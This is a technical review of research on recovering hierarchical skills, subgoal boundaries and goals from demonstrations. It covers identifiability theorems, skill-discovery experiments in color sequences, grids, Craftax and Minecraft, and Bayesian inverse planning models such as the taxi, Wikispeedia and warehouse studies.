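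Knowing a task's outcome can make its segments informative about each other. Suppose one segment builds the left half of a bridge, another builds the right half, and the bridge stands only if both are sound. If the bridge fell and the left half was sound, we can infer a fault in the right half.

Each segment must last at least two steps because s₄ depends on the action at step 3 and influences the action at step 4. The test doesn't show which of these actions served the task, so both must belong to the same segment. For longer segments, Zheng and colleagues add that the observer may use any state in the segment. This seems to fail for the first state, because the action that led to it belongs to the previous segment. If the previous segment serves the task and the current one does not, the test could still detect a dependence.

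Equal segments also restrict where boundaries can fall. In the corridor, two-step segments end after moves 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the boundary at the door, after move 7, lies inside a segment. Zheng and colleagues reply that two-step segments are short enough to make this effect negligible. The error in locating the boundary would be small, but the theorem's assumption fails for the segment containing the boundary.

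The larger difficulty is that the test needs the value of gᵢ. Zheng and colleagues list the task variables as observed when they explain why observers can apply the test, and their algorithm takes these variables as input. "Unsupervised" therefore means that the observer has the tasks but no labels showing which steps belong to each one.

If the tasks are not available, they suggest inferring a representation of them from the data and applying the same tests to it, but the theorem does not establish that this representation matches the true tasks. They also suggest starting with a large pool of candidate tasks and having the algorithm select the relevant ones. The observer then does not need to know in advance which tasks matter, but the right tasks must be in the pool, and the observer must still know their values.

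The test is also suited to task variables that record outcomes, such as whether the bridge stands or falls. If the variable instead records an instruction that caused the actions in both segments, knowing it removes the dependence between them, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the segments do not share a task. If the data contain only successful demonstrations, every task variable has the same value throughout. All the tasks then act as selection variables at once, so a dependence between two segments no longer shows which task they share.

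In simulations with 8 to 20 time steps and up to ten tasks, the algorithm identified tasks more accurately than competing methods, including that of Qiu and colleagues. Each dataset contained 10,000 samples generated from linear equations with Gaussian noise, which provided many examples of each time step. An observer of human demonstrations would instead have to find recordings in which a given step, such as the fourth, played the same role each time.

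A harder test used sports videos, where the tasks were interactions between players. The program represented these tasks using an existing model of images and text. Its mean average precision was 0.25, where 1 is a perfect ranking of labels, while the other methods scored between 0.09 and 0.12. This suggests that the approach can help outside simulations, but the result is far from the exact recovery that the theorem guarantees with unlimited data.

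### A slow level above a fast one

In *Hierarchical Action Learning for Weakly-Supervised Action Segmentation*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) model a video with two levels of variables. Visual variables change quickly and determine each frame, while action variables change more slowly and influence the visual ones. The goal is to recover the action variables.

The first of the proof's two stages uses five adjacent frames to identify both levels together, up to an invertible transformation, which matches the earlier theorem on layered causes. The proof requires a condition similar to that theorem's on how the hidden variables affect the frames, as well as continuous, bounded probability densities.

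The second stage separates the levels. It requires each block of action variables to influence at least two visual variables, and the transitions to be invertible once noise is included. The visual variables before and after the current frame then have separate sources of noise, but the same action variables influence both, so anything the two sides share must come from the action level.

One first-stage condition is hard to reconcile with the model. It requires different combinations of visual and action variables to give different distributions of the current frame. But the model makes that frame an exact function of the visual variables alone, so changing only the action variables doesn't change the frame. The theorem seems to need a weaker condition, perhaps one that applies to several frames together.

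Even if the proof can be repaired, it would recover the slow variables only up to an invertible transformation, which does not determine what they mean or where one skill ends. The supplement to *Hierarchical Action Learning for Weakly-Supervised Action Segmentation* says that the densities require continuous hidden variables, whereas a sequence of separate skills jumps from one category to the next.

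To label the frames, Huang and colleagues also train their program on transcripts, which list the actions in each video in order. On the Breakfast dataset, about 77 hours of people preparing food, the program labeled 56.3% of frames correctly, compared with 53.9% for the best earlier method they list. Each transcript gives the names and number of the segments, so the program has to find only when each one begins and ends. It does this with the help of a penalty for rapid changes at the action level, which assumes that actions change slowly.

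### Which ambiguities the theorems remove

None of these results recovers the subgoals, boundaries and depth of a hierarchy from states and actions alone. They make progress on different parts of the problem:

| Result | Which subgoal | Which boundary | How many levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | The tests require its value | The tests do not determine it; the pattern-finding program uses penalties and a length limit | The tests do not determine it |
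| Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | Identifies pairs of steps under joint selection, but not the criterion | Not determined | One layer of selection variables |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | The observer supplies the tasks | Determined to the nearest segment, if the segments are fine enough | One layer of tasks |
| Huang and colleagues | Identifies slow variables, up to a transformation | Not determined by the theorem | Two, by assumption |

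The 2026 theorem of Zheng and colleagues makes the most progress on boundaries, but its proof assumes that tasks have no effects of their own. This excludes the nested plan for the corridor, in which opening the door contributes to the larger task of leaving. Knowing whether the walker left gives the observer some information about whether the door opened, so the smaller task no longer blocks dependence as the proof requires. Qiu and colleagues allow subgoals to contribute to larger ones, as when walking to the door is part of a journey to New York. They prove that their first test remains valid when such higher levels exist, so passing it gives no evidence about how many levels there are.

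## Skill-learning experiments with known subtask boundaries

Proofs describe what an observer could learn under ideal conditions. To find out what programs learn in practice, researchers generate demonstrations from a few chosen skills, so they know where each skill begins and ends. They then remove the labels, train a program on the sequences, and compare the boundaries it finds with the true ones.

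Most of these comparisons use three scores. Precision is the share of the program's boundaries that are true, and recall is the share of the true boundaries that the program finds. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are high. Suppose the corridor walker's true boundaries were after moves 4 and 7. A program that put a boundary in all nine gaps between moves would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/9, giving an F1 of 0.36.

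Experiments with known subtask boundaries can show that a program reproduces the data well but infers the wrong structure. Because the experimenters chose the subtasks themselves, the results don't reveal what a human demonstrator intended. A program that searches for repeated patterns will do well on data made of repeated patterns, whether or not people structure their behavior that way.

Datasets also differ in how well the experimenters know which skills produced the behavior. In the simplest datasets, they choose each skill at random and record it. In others, a planning algorithm or a trained network produces the behavior, and the experimenters place a boundary at each notable event, such as the agent picking up an object. Those boundaries describe the task, and the demonstrator may not have had skills that match them.

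### Good fit with the wrong boundaries

Jiang and colleagues pointed out that one skill per recording and one skill per step both reproduce the data perfectly, and they tested how trained programs divide the data. Their Simple Colors dataset contains sequences of 18 single-color images (frames). Each sequence joins six independently drawn patterns of three frames. A pattern is all yellow with probability 0.4, all blue with probability 0.4, or all green with probability 0.2. In a second dataset, Conditional Colors, the three patterns are equally likely, but a yellow pattern turns purple if it follows a blue or yellow one. The sequences contain no actions, so the experiments test only how a program divides a sequence.

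One of the two programs was VTA, a model Kim, Ahn and Bengio introduced in 2019. It cuts a sequence into segments, labels each one, and learns by maximizing a lower bound on the likelihood. The other program uses the same model but adds a penalty on the code length shown in the table below, which is the information needed to list the labels. Both could use up to ten labels. Jiang and colleagues trained each program five times, each time with a different seed, the number that sets its random starting values.

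| | Simple, likelihood only | Simple, with compression | Conditional, likelihood only | Conditional, with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit (lower is better) | 2868 ± 43 | 2838 ± 19 | 2832 ± 7.7 | 2827 ± 1.9 |
| Precision | 0.87 ± 0.19 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.84 ± 0.22 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Recall | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.16 | 0.83 ± 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.82 ± 0.13 | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.83 ± 0.19 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
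| Code length | 7.58 ± 1.3 | 6.34 ± 0.75 | 9.17 ± 1.76 | 6.83 ± 0.51 |

The average fits differ by about 1% on Simple Colors and 0.2% on Conditional Colors, while the F1 scores differ by 0.09 and 0.07. Some of VTA's segments covered several patterns and others covered only part of one, which an observer would hardly have noticed from the fit alone.

In Simple Colors, the true boundary between two neighboring patterns is invisible when they have the same color, which happens with probability 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. Six yellow frames in a row could be two uses of a three-frame skill or one use of a longer skill, the same ambiguity as in the example of the worker who packs ten boxes. Here, every run of one color lasts a multiple of three frames, which suggests a three-frame skill. The boundaries also fall after frames 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 in every sequence, so a program could get a perfect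 score without using the colors.

### What the compression penalty leaves undecided

The penalty is the average number of segments per sequence multiplied by the entropy of the labels, which is the average information needed to specify one label. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In Simple Colors, specifying one pattern takes

−0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 1.055 nats,

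so a sequence of six takes about 6.3. Jiang and colleagues describe this encoding, with one label for each pattern, as optimal. Others tie with it, however.

| What one label covers | Segments per sequence | Labels needed | Code length in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 18 | 3 | 19.0 |
| One pattern | 6 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Two patterns | 3 | 9 | 6.3 |
| Three patterns | 2 | 27 | 6.3 |
| The whole sequence | 1 | 729 | 6.3 |

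The patterns are independent, so a pair carries exactly twice as much information as a single pattern, and a sequence contains half as many pairs. The penalty therefore rules out one-frame skills but does not favor separating two patterns that the program has merged. The limit of ten labels excludes the last two rows but still allows nine pairs. A program that learned pairs would place no false boundaries but would miss about half of the true ones.

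The compression model's results on Simple Colors give some support to the same conclusion. Its average code length was almost exactly the minimum and its precision was 0.99, yet it missed 15% of the boundaries. The model could have missed them by merging patterns, but averages over five runs cannot confirm this. In rare cases, Jiang and colleagues found a code length below the minimum because the program used less information by reproducing the frames imperfectly.

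The tie exists because the penalty covers the list of labels but not the description of the skills. A complete description would be longer for nine skills than for three. Jiang and colleagues leave penalizing the skill descriptions to future work and cite evidence that training a neural network already favors simple solutions.

The accuracy of the boundaries also depends on the weight of the penalty, which was fixed at 0.1 for the scores above. On Conditional Colors, weights of 0.01 and 0.3 gave F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.82, about the same as with no penalty. The most accurate boundaries came when the program adjusted the weight during training, which raised F1 to 0.99 on both datasets. This version shortens the code as long as the fit stays within a limit, which Jiang and colleagues suggest setting at about 5% worse than the fit without compression.

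### Equivalent solutions or failed training

VTA's F1 varied a good deal between seeds. Its runs may have found different solutions that fit equally well, or some may have stopped at poor solutions.

Failed training was at least part of the cause. VTA is trained only to improve the fit, yet its average fit was worse than that of the compression model, which is also trained on a second objective. Both use the same underlying model, so at least one VTA run must have stopped short of the best fit it could reach. Checking whether the runs with poor fits also had the poor boundaries would require the fit and F1 of each run, but Jiang and colleagues report only averages. Even those numbers would not completely settle the matter, because both programs maximize a lower bound on the likelihood, and two explanations with the same likelihood can have different bounds.

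A second experiment separates the two causes better. An agent in a grid of 100 cells must pick up three objects in a given order. The grid also contains walls and three other objects. Jiang and colleagues generated 2,000 demonstrations with breadth-first search, a planning algorithm that finds shortest paths. They left the list of required objects out of the data and counted each pickup as a true boundary. They trained every program three times and kept the run that did best on that program's own objective.

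This test also included DDO, which Fox, Krishnan and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017). DDO learns options by maximizing likelihood, and applying it again to those options adds a higher level. Jiang and colleagues used DDO with one level of options and trained it with VTA's procedure instead of its original one.

| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
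| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| DDO, skills of at least three steps | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| VTA, skills of at least three steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Compression model, skills of at least three steps | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Without a minimum skill length, DDO and VTA learned skills that last a single action. Researchers call this option collapse, a term that also covers the opposite case, in which one option performs the whole task and the others go unused. All the programs still learned to reproduce the demonstrations, so the collapse was not a failure of training. Longer skills would not have improved the likelihood.

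One-action skills are a bad solution for the compression model because they make the code much longer. Jiang and colleagues found that training could still get stuck on them, so they forced every skill to last at least three steps during training. Option collapse is therefore an optimization failure under the compression objective, whereas under the other objective it ties with other solutions, even though the resulting skills look the same in both cases.

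Every pattern in the color test lasts exactly three frames, so the minimum segment length of three steps would have revealed much of the answer. According to the main text, the color test had no minimum, to isolate the effect of compression. An appendix on the test mentions one, but some of VTA's segments were shorter than three frames, so at least VTA cannot have used it.

True skills in the grid last about 5.3 steps on average, not three, because a true skill ends at a share of 0.19 of the steps. This share equals the precision of one-action skills, which put a boundary at every step. A true skill can also be shorter than three steps, since reaching and picking up an object in the next cell takes only two. The minimum by itself helped little. With it, DDO and VTA reached precisions of only 0.26 and 0.27, compared with the 0.19 expected from boundaries placed at random. Most of the compression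 model's advantage must therefore come from the penalty, or from the penalty and the minimum together.

### Correct boundaries with the wrong subgoals

The compression model found when the agent moved from one object to the next, but not what the agent was looking for. The missing list specified types of object, such as a tree or a diamond, but each learned skill picked up every type about equally often. The skills differed in the location of the objects they collected, with one tending to collect objects above the agent and another those above and to the right.

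"Fetch the tree" and "fetch the object above you" explain the same moves when the tree is above the agent. The compression penalty can favor the second kind of skill. If the ten object types are equally likely, listing three takes 3 × ln 10 ≈ 6.9 nats. The trained model regularly used only seven of its ten skills, and listing three of those takes at most 3 × ln 7 ≈ 5.8 nats. An observer who inferred the demonstrator's aims from the shortest code would conclude that the demonstrator chose objects by direction.

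Jiang and colleagues care mainly about how much the skills help an agent with new tasks, which is only loosely related to boundary accuracy. When a new task required three objects, DDO with the minimum length helped about as much as the compression model, although DDO's F1 was 0.35. Its skills moved toward objects and then ended in seemingly random places, which was still useful for exploration. With five objects, DDO needed more than eight times as many steps as the compression model to learn the task, even when the agent earned a reward for each object.

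### A grammar of skills in Craftax and Minecraft

All these programs learn one level of skills. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) adds further levels. Its method, HiSD, first uses image features to assign each frame of a recording to one of K skills, favoring labels that do not change too quickly. It then replaces each run of identical labels with a single symbol, so a recording becomes a short string such as "wood, table, pickaxe". The Sequitur algorithm turns these strings into a grammar, whose rules serve as the larger skills.

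Sequitur replaces any pair of neighboring symbols that occurs twice with a new symbol, and removes any rule used only once. If every recording of the corridor read "key, door, exit", it would first group the key and the door. Because this group always precedes the exit, it would then merge all three into a single group. It would never produce "leave" as a unit, even if the demonstrator had planned that way. The grammar can contain smaller groups only when the order of skills varies between recordings.

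Harvey and colleagues tested HiSD on 500 recordings for each of four tasks in Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which a planning algorithm gathered materials and made tools. They also used 500 Minecraft recordings from a network trained on gameplay videos. The true labels come from game events, such as a change in the agent's inventory. Nobody knows whether the Minecraft network has internal skills that correspond to these events.

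The next table gives the percentage overlap between true and recovered skills, with 95% confidence intervals over five seeds. For each skill, the overlap is the number of frames that both the program and the true labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. A recovered skill must match the same true skill in all recordings. OMPN and CompILE are earlier methods that also learn from the agent's actions.

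| Task | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax: wood and stone, twice each, in any order | 58 ± 16 | 72 ± 11 | 74 ± 4 |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, fixed order | 65 ± 17 | 26 ± 4 | 40 ± 18 |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, varied order | 56 ± 3 | 21 ± 2 | 29 ± 3 |
| Craftax: six different goals | 53 ± 11 | 34 ± 13 | 41 ± 8 |
| Minecraft: 14 broad skills | 33 ± 5 | 8 ± 4 | 5 ± 2 |
| Minecraft: 44 detailed skills | 12 ± 1 | 7 ± 3 | 2 ± 1 |

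HiSD did best on every task except the simplest. The Minecraft comparison is less even than the others because Harvey and colleagues used an automated search to choose HiSD's settings there but chose the other two methods' settings by hand.

To judge the hierarchies, they counted the different trees each method produced for the 500 recordings and measured their average depth. CompILE produces no trees.

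| Task | Different trees: true labels | HiSD | OMPN | Average depth: true labels | HiSD | OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 9 | 9 | 499 | 3.98 | 3.21 | 3.34 |
| Stone pickaxe, fixed order | 1 | 36 | 500 | 3.00 | 6.02 | 4.94 |
| Stone pickaxe, varied order | 7 | 47 | 500 | 5.19 | 5.49 | 4.88 |
| Six different goals | 5 | 13 | 391 | 3.53 | 4.31 | 3.11 |
| Minecraft, 14 skills | 151 | 500 | 500 | 8.15 | 8.52 | 4.90 |
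| Minecraft, 44 skills | 293 | 500 | 500 | 8.15 | 8.48 | 4.90 |

Harvey and colleagues made the "true" trees by running their own version of Sequitur on the true labels. A match therefore shows that HiSD labeled the segments correctly, but not that the demonstrator grouped its skills in this way. Even correct labels may not determine a tree. The true labels produced nine trees, although two pieces of wood and two of stone can be ordered in only six ways. If the recordings followed the task description, the algorithm must have given different trees to some recordings with the same order of skills.

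Labeling errors can also add levels to a tree. In the fixed-order pickaxe task, the true labels give the same flat tree for every recording. HiSD produced 36 trees that were on average twice as deep, because labeling errors made identical recordings look different and Sequitur built groups from the parts they still shared. Harvey and colleagues call one of these deeper trees more informative than the flat one. It may be more useful to a learner, but its extra levels do not come from the demonstrations.

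In conference slides about the varied-order task, Harvey and colleagues describe HiSD's tree as structurally identical to the true one, referring to the best of its 47 trees. The analysis of the hierarchies also uses only one training run per method, the one whose segments agreed best with the true labels. An observer without those labels could not choose a run this way, and one run cannot show whether different seeds lead to the same hierarchy.

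### What the experimenters supply

Every method in these experiments is given some information about the answer. The entries for OMPN and CompILE follow Harvey and colleagues, who gave both methods the true order of the skills.

| Method | Number of skills | Segments in a recording | Number of levels | Length of a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression model, colors | At most 10 (true number 3) | Not supplied | One | No limit, according to the main text |
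| Compression model, grid | At most 10 | Not supplied | One | At least 3 steps in training |
| VTA in its original form | No fixed list | Maximum number | One | Maximum |
| Factorization method of Qiu and colleagues, colors | 3 | Not supplied | One | At most 3 steps, the true length |
| CompILE | True number | True number and order | One | Average length |
| OMPN | True number | True order | Supplied | Not supplied |
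| HiSD | True number | Not supplied | Left to the grammar | Not supplied |

Jiang and colleagues removed VTA's two upper limits for their comparison because they regard such limits as a strong hint that an observer would not normally have. VTA's poor scores therefore show the results of maximizing likelihood without these limits, and the original version might have scored better.

The supplied numbers can almost determine the result. Qiu and colleagues' method reached an F1 of 0.99 over five seeds in both versions of the test on their own color data, which consist of sequences of 300 noisy numbers instead of images. If no pattern may last longer than three steps, a sequence needs at least 100 patterns. Covering it with exactly 100 requires starting a new one every three steps, which reproduces the true boundaries. The method's penalty on pattern starts favors this solution.

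Qiu and colleagues compare their score of 0.99 with the 0.91 and 0.90 that the earlier paper reported for the fixed-weight version of the compression model. The version that adjusts its own weight also reached 0.99, on images and without a maximum length.

HiSD can perform much worse when K, the number of skills it may use, is set incorrectly. When Harvey and colleagues varied K in the fixed-order pickaxe task, which has five skills, the average overlap was 78% with K = 5, 47% with K = 6 and 76% with K = 7. The drop at K = 6 does not fit their description of the method as fairly robust to values that are too high. In the wood and stone task, raising K from the true value of 2 to 3 lowered the overlap from 72% to 40%.

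These studies have not tested the number of levels in a comparable way. The closest case is a second color dataset from Qiu and colleagues, which has two patterns of ten steps, each made up of three shorter runs of a single color. When set to two patterns and a maximum length of ten steps, their method found the long patterns. With a maximum of four steps, it could not have found them and would be expected to find the single-color runs instead. Both the long patterns and the shorter runs are real regularities in the data, and the maximum length determines which of them the method reports.

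Jiang and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Harvey and colleagues do not vary the number of levels while keeping the true structure fixed, and they do not measure how closely the hierarchies from different seeds agree. To do both, experimenters could train models with one, two and three levels, several times each, on demonstrations from a known two-level hierarchy. They would record how well each run predicts new demonstrations and how many groupings it shares with the other runs. If runs with the same number of levels fitted equally well but grouped the skills differently, that would be direct evidence of equivalent hierarchies. If the runs that disagreed also fitted worse, poor training would be the more likely cause of the disagreement.

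## Simulations that infer a planner's goals without knowing its options

An observer who cannot determine a demonstrator's hierarchy may still be able to determine the demonstrator's goal. The observer can average over many hierarchies instead of choosing one, weighting each by its prior probability and by how well it fits the observed behavior. The goal is clear if most of the weight falls on hierarchies that imply the same goal.

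Cundy and Filan apply this idea to a planner that chooses among options. Let R be the reward, O the planner's menu of options, and ω a hidden sequence of options from that menu. The probability of a reward given the demonstration τ is then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(R) Σ P(O) Σ P(τ, ω | R, O),

where the outer sum covers the menus and the inner sum covers the option sequences.

### Adding up the option sequences

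The planner can choose any individual action or one of some longer options. Whenever an option ends, the planner chooses the next one by the Boltzmann rule, and it values each option on the assumption that its later choices will also be noisy. Like a well-practiced skill, a longer option runs either without errors or with fewer errors than the choices between options.

Cundy and Filan compute the inner sum by listing the option sequences. Their procedure starts at the first state and finds every option that could have produced the next stretch of the record exactly. It then repeats the search from each state where such an option could have ended, multiplying the probabilities as it goes.

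Suppose the walker, in every cell of the corridor, takes a single step right with probability 0.5, chooses an option that goes to the next landmark (the key, the door or the exit) with probability 0.4, and does something else with probability 0.1. It can reach the key in five ways, by choosing the option in cell 0, 1, 2 or 3, or by taking four single steps. There are four ways to get from the key to the door and four from the door to the exit, which makes 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 sequences.

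Together, these sequences give the walk a probability of 0.55. The sequence of three landmark options contributes 0.064 and the sequence of ten single steps only 0.001, so most of the total comes from sequences that mix steps and options. Even an observer who knew which options were available would be unsure which moves were part of one.

Such lists soon become too long. Cundy and Filan estimate that if options lead to m landmarks, each from n other states, there are nᵐ sequences. With five landmarks, each reachable from ten states, there would be 100,000 sequences.

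The observer can compute the sum without a full list, however. Because the planner's choice depends only on the current state, the observer can store one number for each point in the record, the probability that the planner produced all the moves so far and is now making a choice. The observer calculates each number from the earlier ones. For ten moves, the observer considers 55 stretches of the record, regardless of how many sequences they can form. Unknown options are harder to handle because the observer has to repeat the calculation for every menu and every reward under consideration.

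### How noise breaks ties

Under the undiscounted Boltzmann rule, the walker could make a mistake at every step, and the three accounts of the corridor tied. If mistakes happen only when the walker chooses an option, a walker that makes fewer choices has fewer chances to go wrong. To keep the numbers simple, suppose each walker has only one kind of option and carries it out perfectly.

| What the walker chooses | Number of choices | Probability of each choice | Probability of the walk |
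|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| "Go to the key", "go to the door", "go to the exit" | 3 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| "Go to the exit" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The walker with three options fits best only because of the assumed probabilities. If the walker chose each single step correctly with probability 0.97, the flat explanation would give the walk a probability of 0.74 and fit best by a small margin. If it chose "go to the exit" with probability 0.8, that explanation would fit best. The ten moves to the right provide no evidence about any of these probabilities.

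More walks could help if some of them contained mistakes. A walker with three options would go wrong only in cells 0, 4 and 7, where it makes its choices, while a flat walker could go wrong anywhere. But the options can be inferred from this pattern only if skills run without errors.

The fit also depends on which options the observer lists. "Go to the exit" has a probability of 0.5 if the walker has one equally attractive alternative. If the observer lists "go to the exit" twice, the Boltzmann rule gives each copy the original's full weight, and the probability of the walk rises to 2/3. Exact copies were harmless when they could split the original's probability between them, but here they improve the fit without adding a new skill.

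### The taxi driver's preferences

Cundy and Filan tested their model on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 cells. The driver picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers the passenger to another. The driver loses 1 point for each move and 10 for each failed attempt to pick up or put down the passenger, and gains 20 for a delivery. The observer knows all this and the passenger's destination, but doesn't know which cells the driver can enter without losing a point. There are up to five of these cells, which might have little traffic or which the driver might enjoy.

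The paper reports about 6.7 million candidate rewards, which matches the number of ways to pick up to five cells in order. If order doesn't matter, there are 68,406 different rewards.

The driver's skills do not quite suit the task. Its habit of going through its workplace to reach a landmark can add two moves to a trip. A flat observer can explain the detour by inferring that the two extra cells carry no penalty, and so mistake a planning habit for a preference. As the number of observed trips grew, the hierarchical model's confidence in the true reward did not fall when it knew the driver's options, while the flat model became increasingly confident that the true reward was wrong.

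The version closest to the observer's real problem treated the options as unknown. With four moves in each of 25 cells, there are 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, possible deterministic policies. Cundy and Filan therefore considered only options that take the driver efficiently to one of 16 cells near the landmarks, and gave equal prior probability to each of the 697 sets of up to three such options. A random search proposed small changes to the reward and the option set together, and replanned the driver's behavior for each proposal.

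After five trips, the true reward had a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 under the flat model. The observer could therefore learn much about the driver's preferences without being told the driver's options. Cundy and Filan add that their method can infer the correct option sets in small environments, but they report the probability of the reward after averaging over option sets.

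This success depended on the driver closely matching the observer's assumptions. The trips came from the same kind of planner that the observer assumed, and the two figures are for the correct noise setting. The rule against large rewards for individual cells also limited how far a preference could produce the same trips as a habit. Without such limits, the observer would again face the problem of how to divide behavior between a planner and a reward.

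### Predicting where Wikipedia players are going

Cundy and Filan tested the model on human players, whose true options nobody knows. In the online game Wikispeedia, players receive two Wikipedia articles and try to get from one to the other by clicking links. The model used the first part of each path to predict the player's target, choosing between the true target and a random article equally far from the player's current page. Guessing would be right half the time.

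The experimenters gave the model extra options, which were skills for reaching the pages that appeared most often in the training half of the data, such as "United States" and "Europe". They chose the number of options that best fitted the training paths, which was about 150. On the other half of the data, average accuracy rose from 62% for the flat model to 66%.

Cundy and Filan find it plausible that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly. But other things could explain the improvement. Popular pages tend to have many links, so a player might click whichever link seems to lead to the best-connected page, without planning a route to "United States" in particular. The paths would still run through the same pages, so a model with options for reaching those pages would predict the paths better.

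The number 150 also describes the whole group. Each player might know 20 topics, with different players knowing different ones. An earlier method by West and Leskovec, which uses only the similarity between articles' texts, was about as accurate without any options. The four-point gain is evidence that the added pages help predict where players go, but only weak evidence that players have a skill for reaching each page.

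### Detours and coincidences

People also infer subgoals from other people's paths, and *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* compares their judgments with those of a Bayesian model. Its experiment used a simulated warehouse with nine items and three delivery points. Each job had one or two lists of items that workers had to deliver. Workers could also pick up other items if doing so added no steps, so collecting an item did not prove it was on a list. For each of 22 jobs, 29 adults saw eight paths and inferred the lists.

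The model assigns each path to a list using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups. A path joins an existing list with probability proportional to the number of paths already in it, and starts a new one with probability proportional to a parameter α. The experimenters set α to 0.015, so before any movements are observed, the probability that all eight paths share one list is 96%. With α = 1, it would be 12.5%.

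A detour is strong evidence for a subgoal in this model. A worker loses 4 points by stepping the wrong way, as in the corridor, so with the experimenters' noise setting of β = 6, such a mistake is e²⁴ (about 26 billion) times less likely than the right step. With β = 1, it would be only about 55 times less likely, and the observer could more easily dismiss a detour as a mistake.

Repeated coincidences can also reveal a subgoal. Suppose a worker has many equally short routes to a delivery point, and half of them pass a certain item. If the worker does not care about the item, the chance that eight routes in a row pass it is 1/256. People and the model both used this kind of evidence to recover two one-item lists in a job where every path was a shortest route. The corridor provides no such evidence, because its only shortest route passes the key.

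The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.973. A version that interpreted each path separately reached 0.644, so combining evidence across paths improved the match. This suggests that people reason in a similar way when they know the rules, which the participants had learned in training. It does not show that the same settings would reveal the plans of a real worker, who might get lost or take a longer route out of habit.

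In a second experiment, a simulated helper watched the start of a worker's path and fetched one item for the worker. After learning from a few earlier paths, the helper did almost as well as one given all the lists. The helper needed to identify only the destination and one useful item, not the worker's whole plan.

### What priors over subgoals decide

A demonstrator may change goals during a single recording, so some models divide the recording. BN-IRL, which Michini and How introduced in 2012, assigns each move to a subgoal. It uses the same kind of prior as the warehouse model, but groups individual moves instead of whole paths.

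BN-IRL uses the discounted choice rule under which a corridor walker's backward steps could reveal its subgoals. Šošić and colleagues object that this rule makes a demonstrator look more competent whenever the observer assumes a larger reward. It also favors subgoals in corners and near the point where the recording stops. They therefore rescale the action values so that the best action in each state has value 1 and the worst has value 0.

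In the corridor, a step to the right then has value 1 and a step to the left has value 0, whichever subgoal lies ahead. The walker makes mistakes equally often at every distance from the subgoal, so its backward steps no longer provide evidence about subgoals. So whether the corridor's subgoals are identifiable depends on a technical choice that Šošić and colleagues made for other reasons.

With this rule, one can calculate how the prior settles the matter. Suppose that mistakes are rare enough to ignore and that each of the 11 cells is equally likely to be a subgoal. If all ten moves share one subgoal, it must be cell 10, which has a probability of 1/11. If the moves divide at the key and the door, the first four fit any subgoal from cell 4 to cell 10, the next three fit any from cell 7 to cell 10, and the last three fit only cell 10. This gives

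7/11 × 4/11 × 1/11.

BN-IRL's prior over groups multiplies the odds of this division by α²/15,120. The combined odds are 65,340 to α² in favor of a single subgoal. The observer would confidently reject the three-part division with α = 1 but prefer it with α above about 256, although the ten moves fit both explanations equally well.

Šošić and colleagues add priors that take account of place or time. Each of their main assumptions settles a different question:

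| Assumption | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Concentration parameter α, in BN-IRL | How readily the model adds another subgoal |
| Possible locations of subgoals | Whether the demonstrator could have aimed at a place it never reached |
| Links between nearby states | Each state always has the same subgoal, and neighboring states tend to share one |
| Links between moves close in time | Consecutive moves tend to share a subgoal, but the agent can return to a state with a different one |
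| Noise setting β | Which deviations are mistakes and which are signs of another subgoal |

For one demonstration on a grid, the place-based and time-based versions both gave sensible accounts, which Šošić and colleagues call "two alternative interpretations of the same behavior". In the first, the agent's aim depends on where it is, and in the second, on how far it has progressed. A recording can distinguish them if the agent returns to a place and acts differently there.

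Šošić and colleagues also tested the time-based version on eight tasks that people had demonstrated by guiding a robot arm. Its errors in locating subgoals were on average more than 70% smaller than BN-IRL's. The correct answers came from segments that the researchers had marked by hand, so the improvement measures agreement with a human reading of the movements. Errors were largest near the marked boundaries, which they attribute to the labels being somewhat subjective there.

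A prior over the number of groups also cannot make up for too little evidence in the behavior. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) group whole trajectories by the reward behind them, without subgoals. Their simulated experts liked or disliked objects of certain colors on a grid. With two kinds of expert, the program sorted all 20 trajectories correctly. With three kinds, it scored 0.58 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, and changing α did not raise the score.

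One kind of expert was supposed to like blue objects and avoid red ones, but the grid had no blue objects, so no amount of data from it could have revealed the liking for blue. On another grid, which had all the relevant colors, the score was 0.48 because different experts often took similar paths. Longer recordings might separate those experts, since their behavior was not identical.

The study also shows that an unfinished search can resemble an effect of the prior. In a 300-round test of different settings, the program found three groups when α was between 1 and 5, and four when α was 7 or 10. In the main experiment, with α = 5 and 500 rounds, it found the correct two.

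### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a recent robotics paper, extends the sum over hidden plans to physical movements. It represents a demonstrator's intent as a short program that turns a scene into goals, ordered subgoals and constraints. The method has separate noise settings for how reliably the demonstrator chooses a good plan and how efficiently it carries out that plan, so a clumsy movement need not imply a poor choice of plan.

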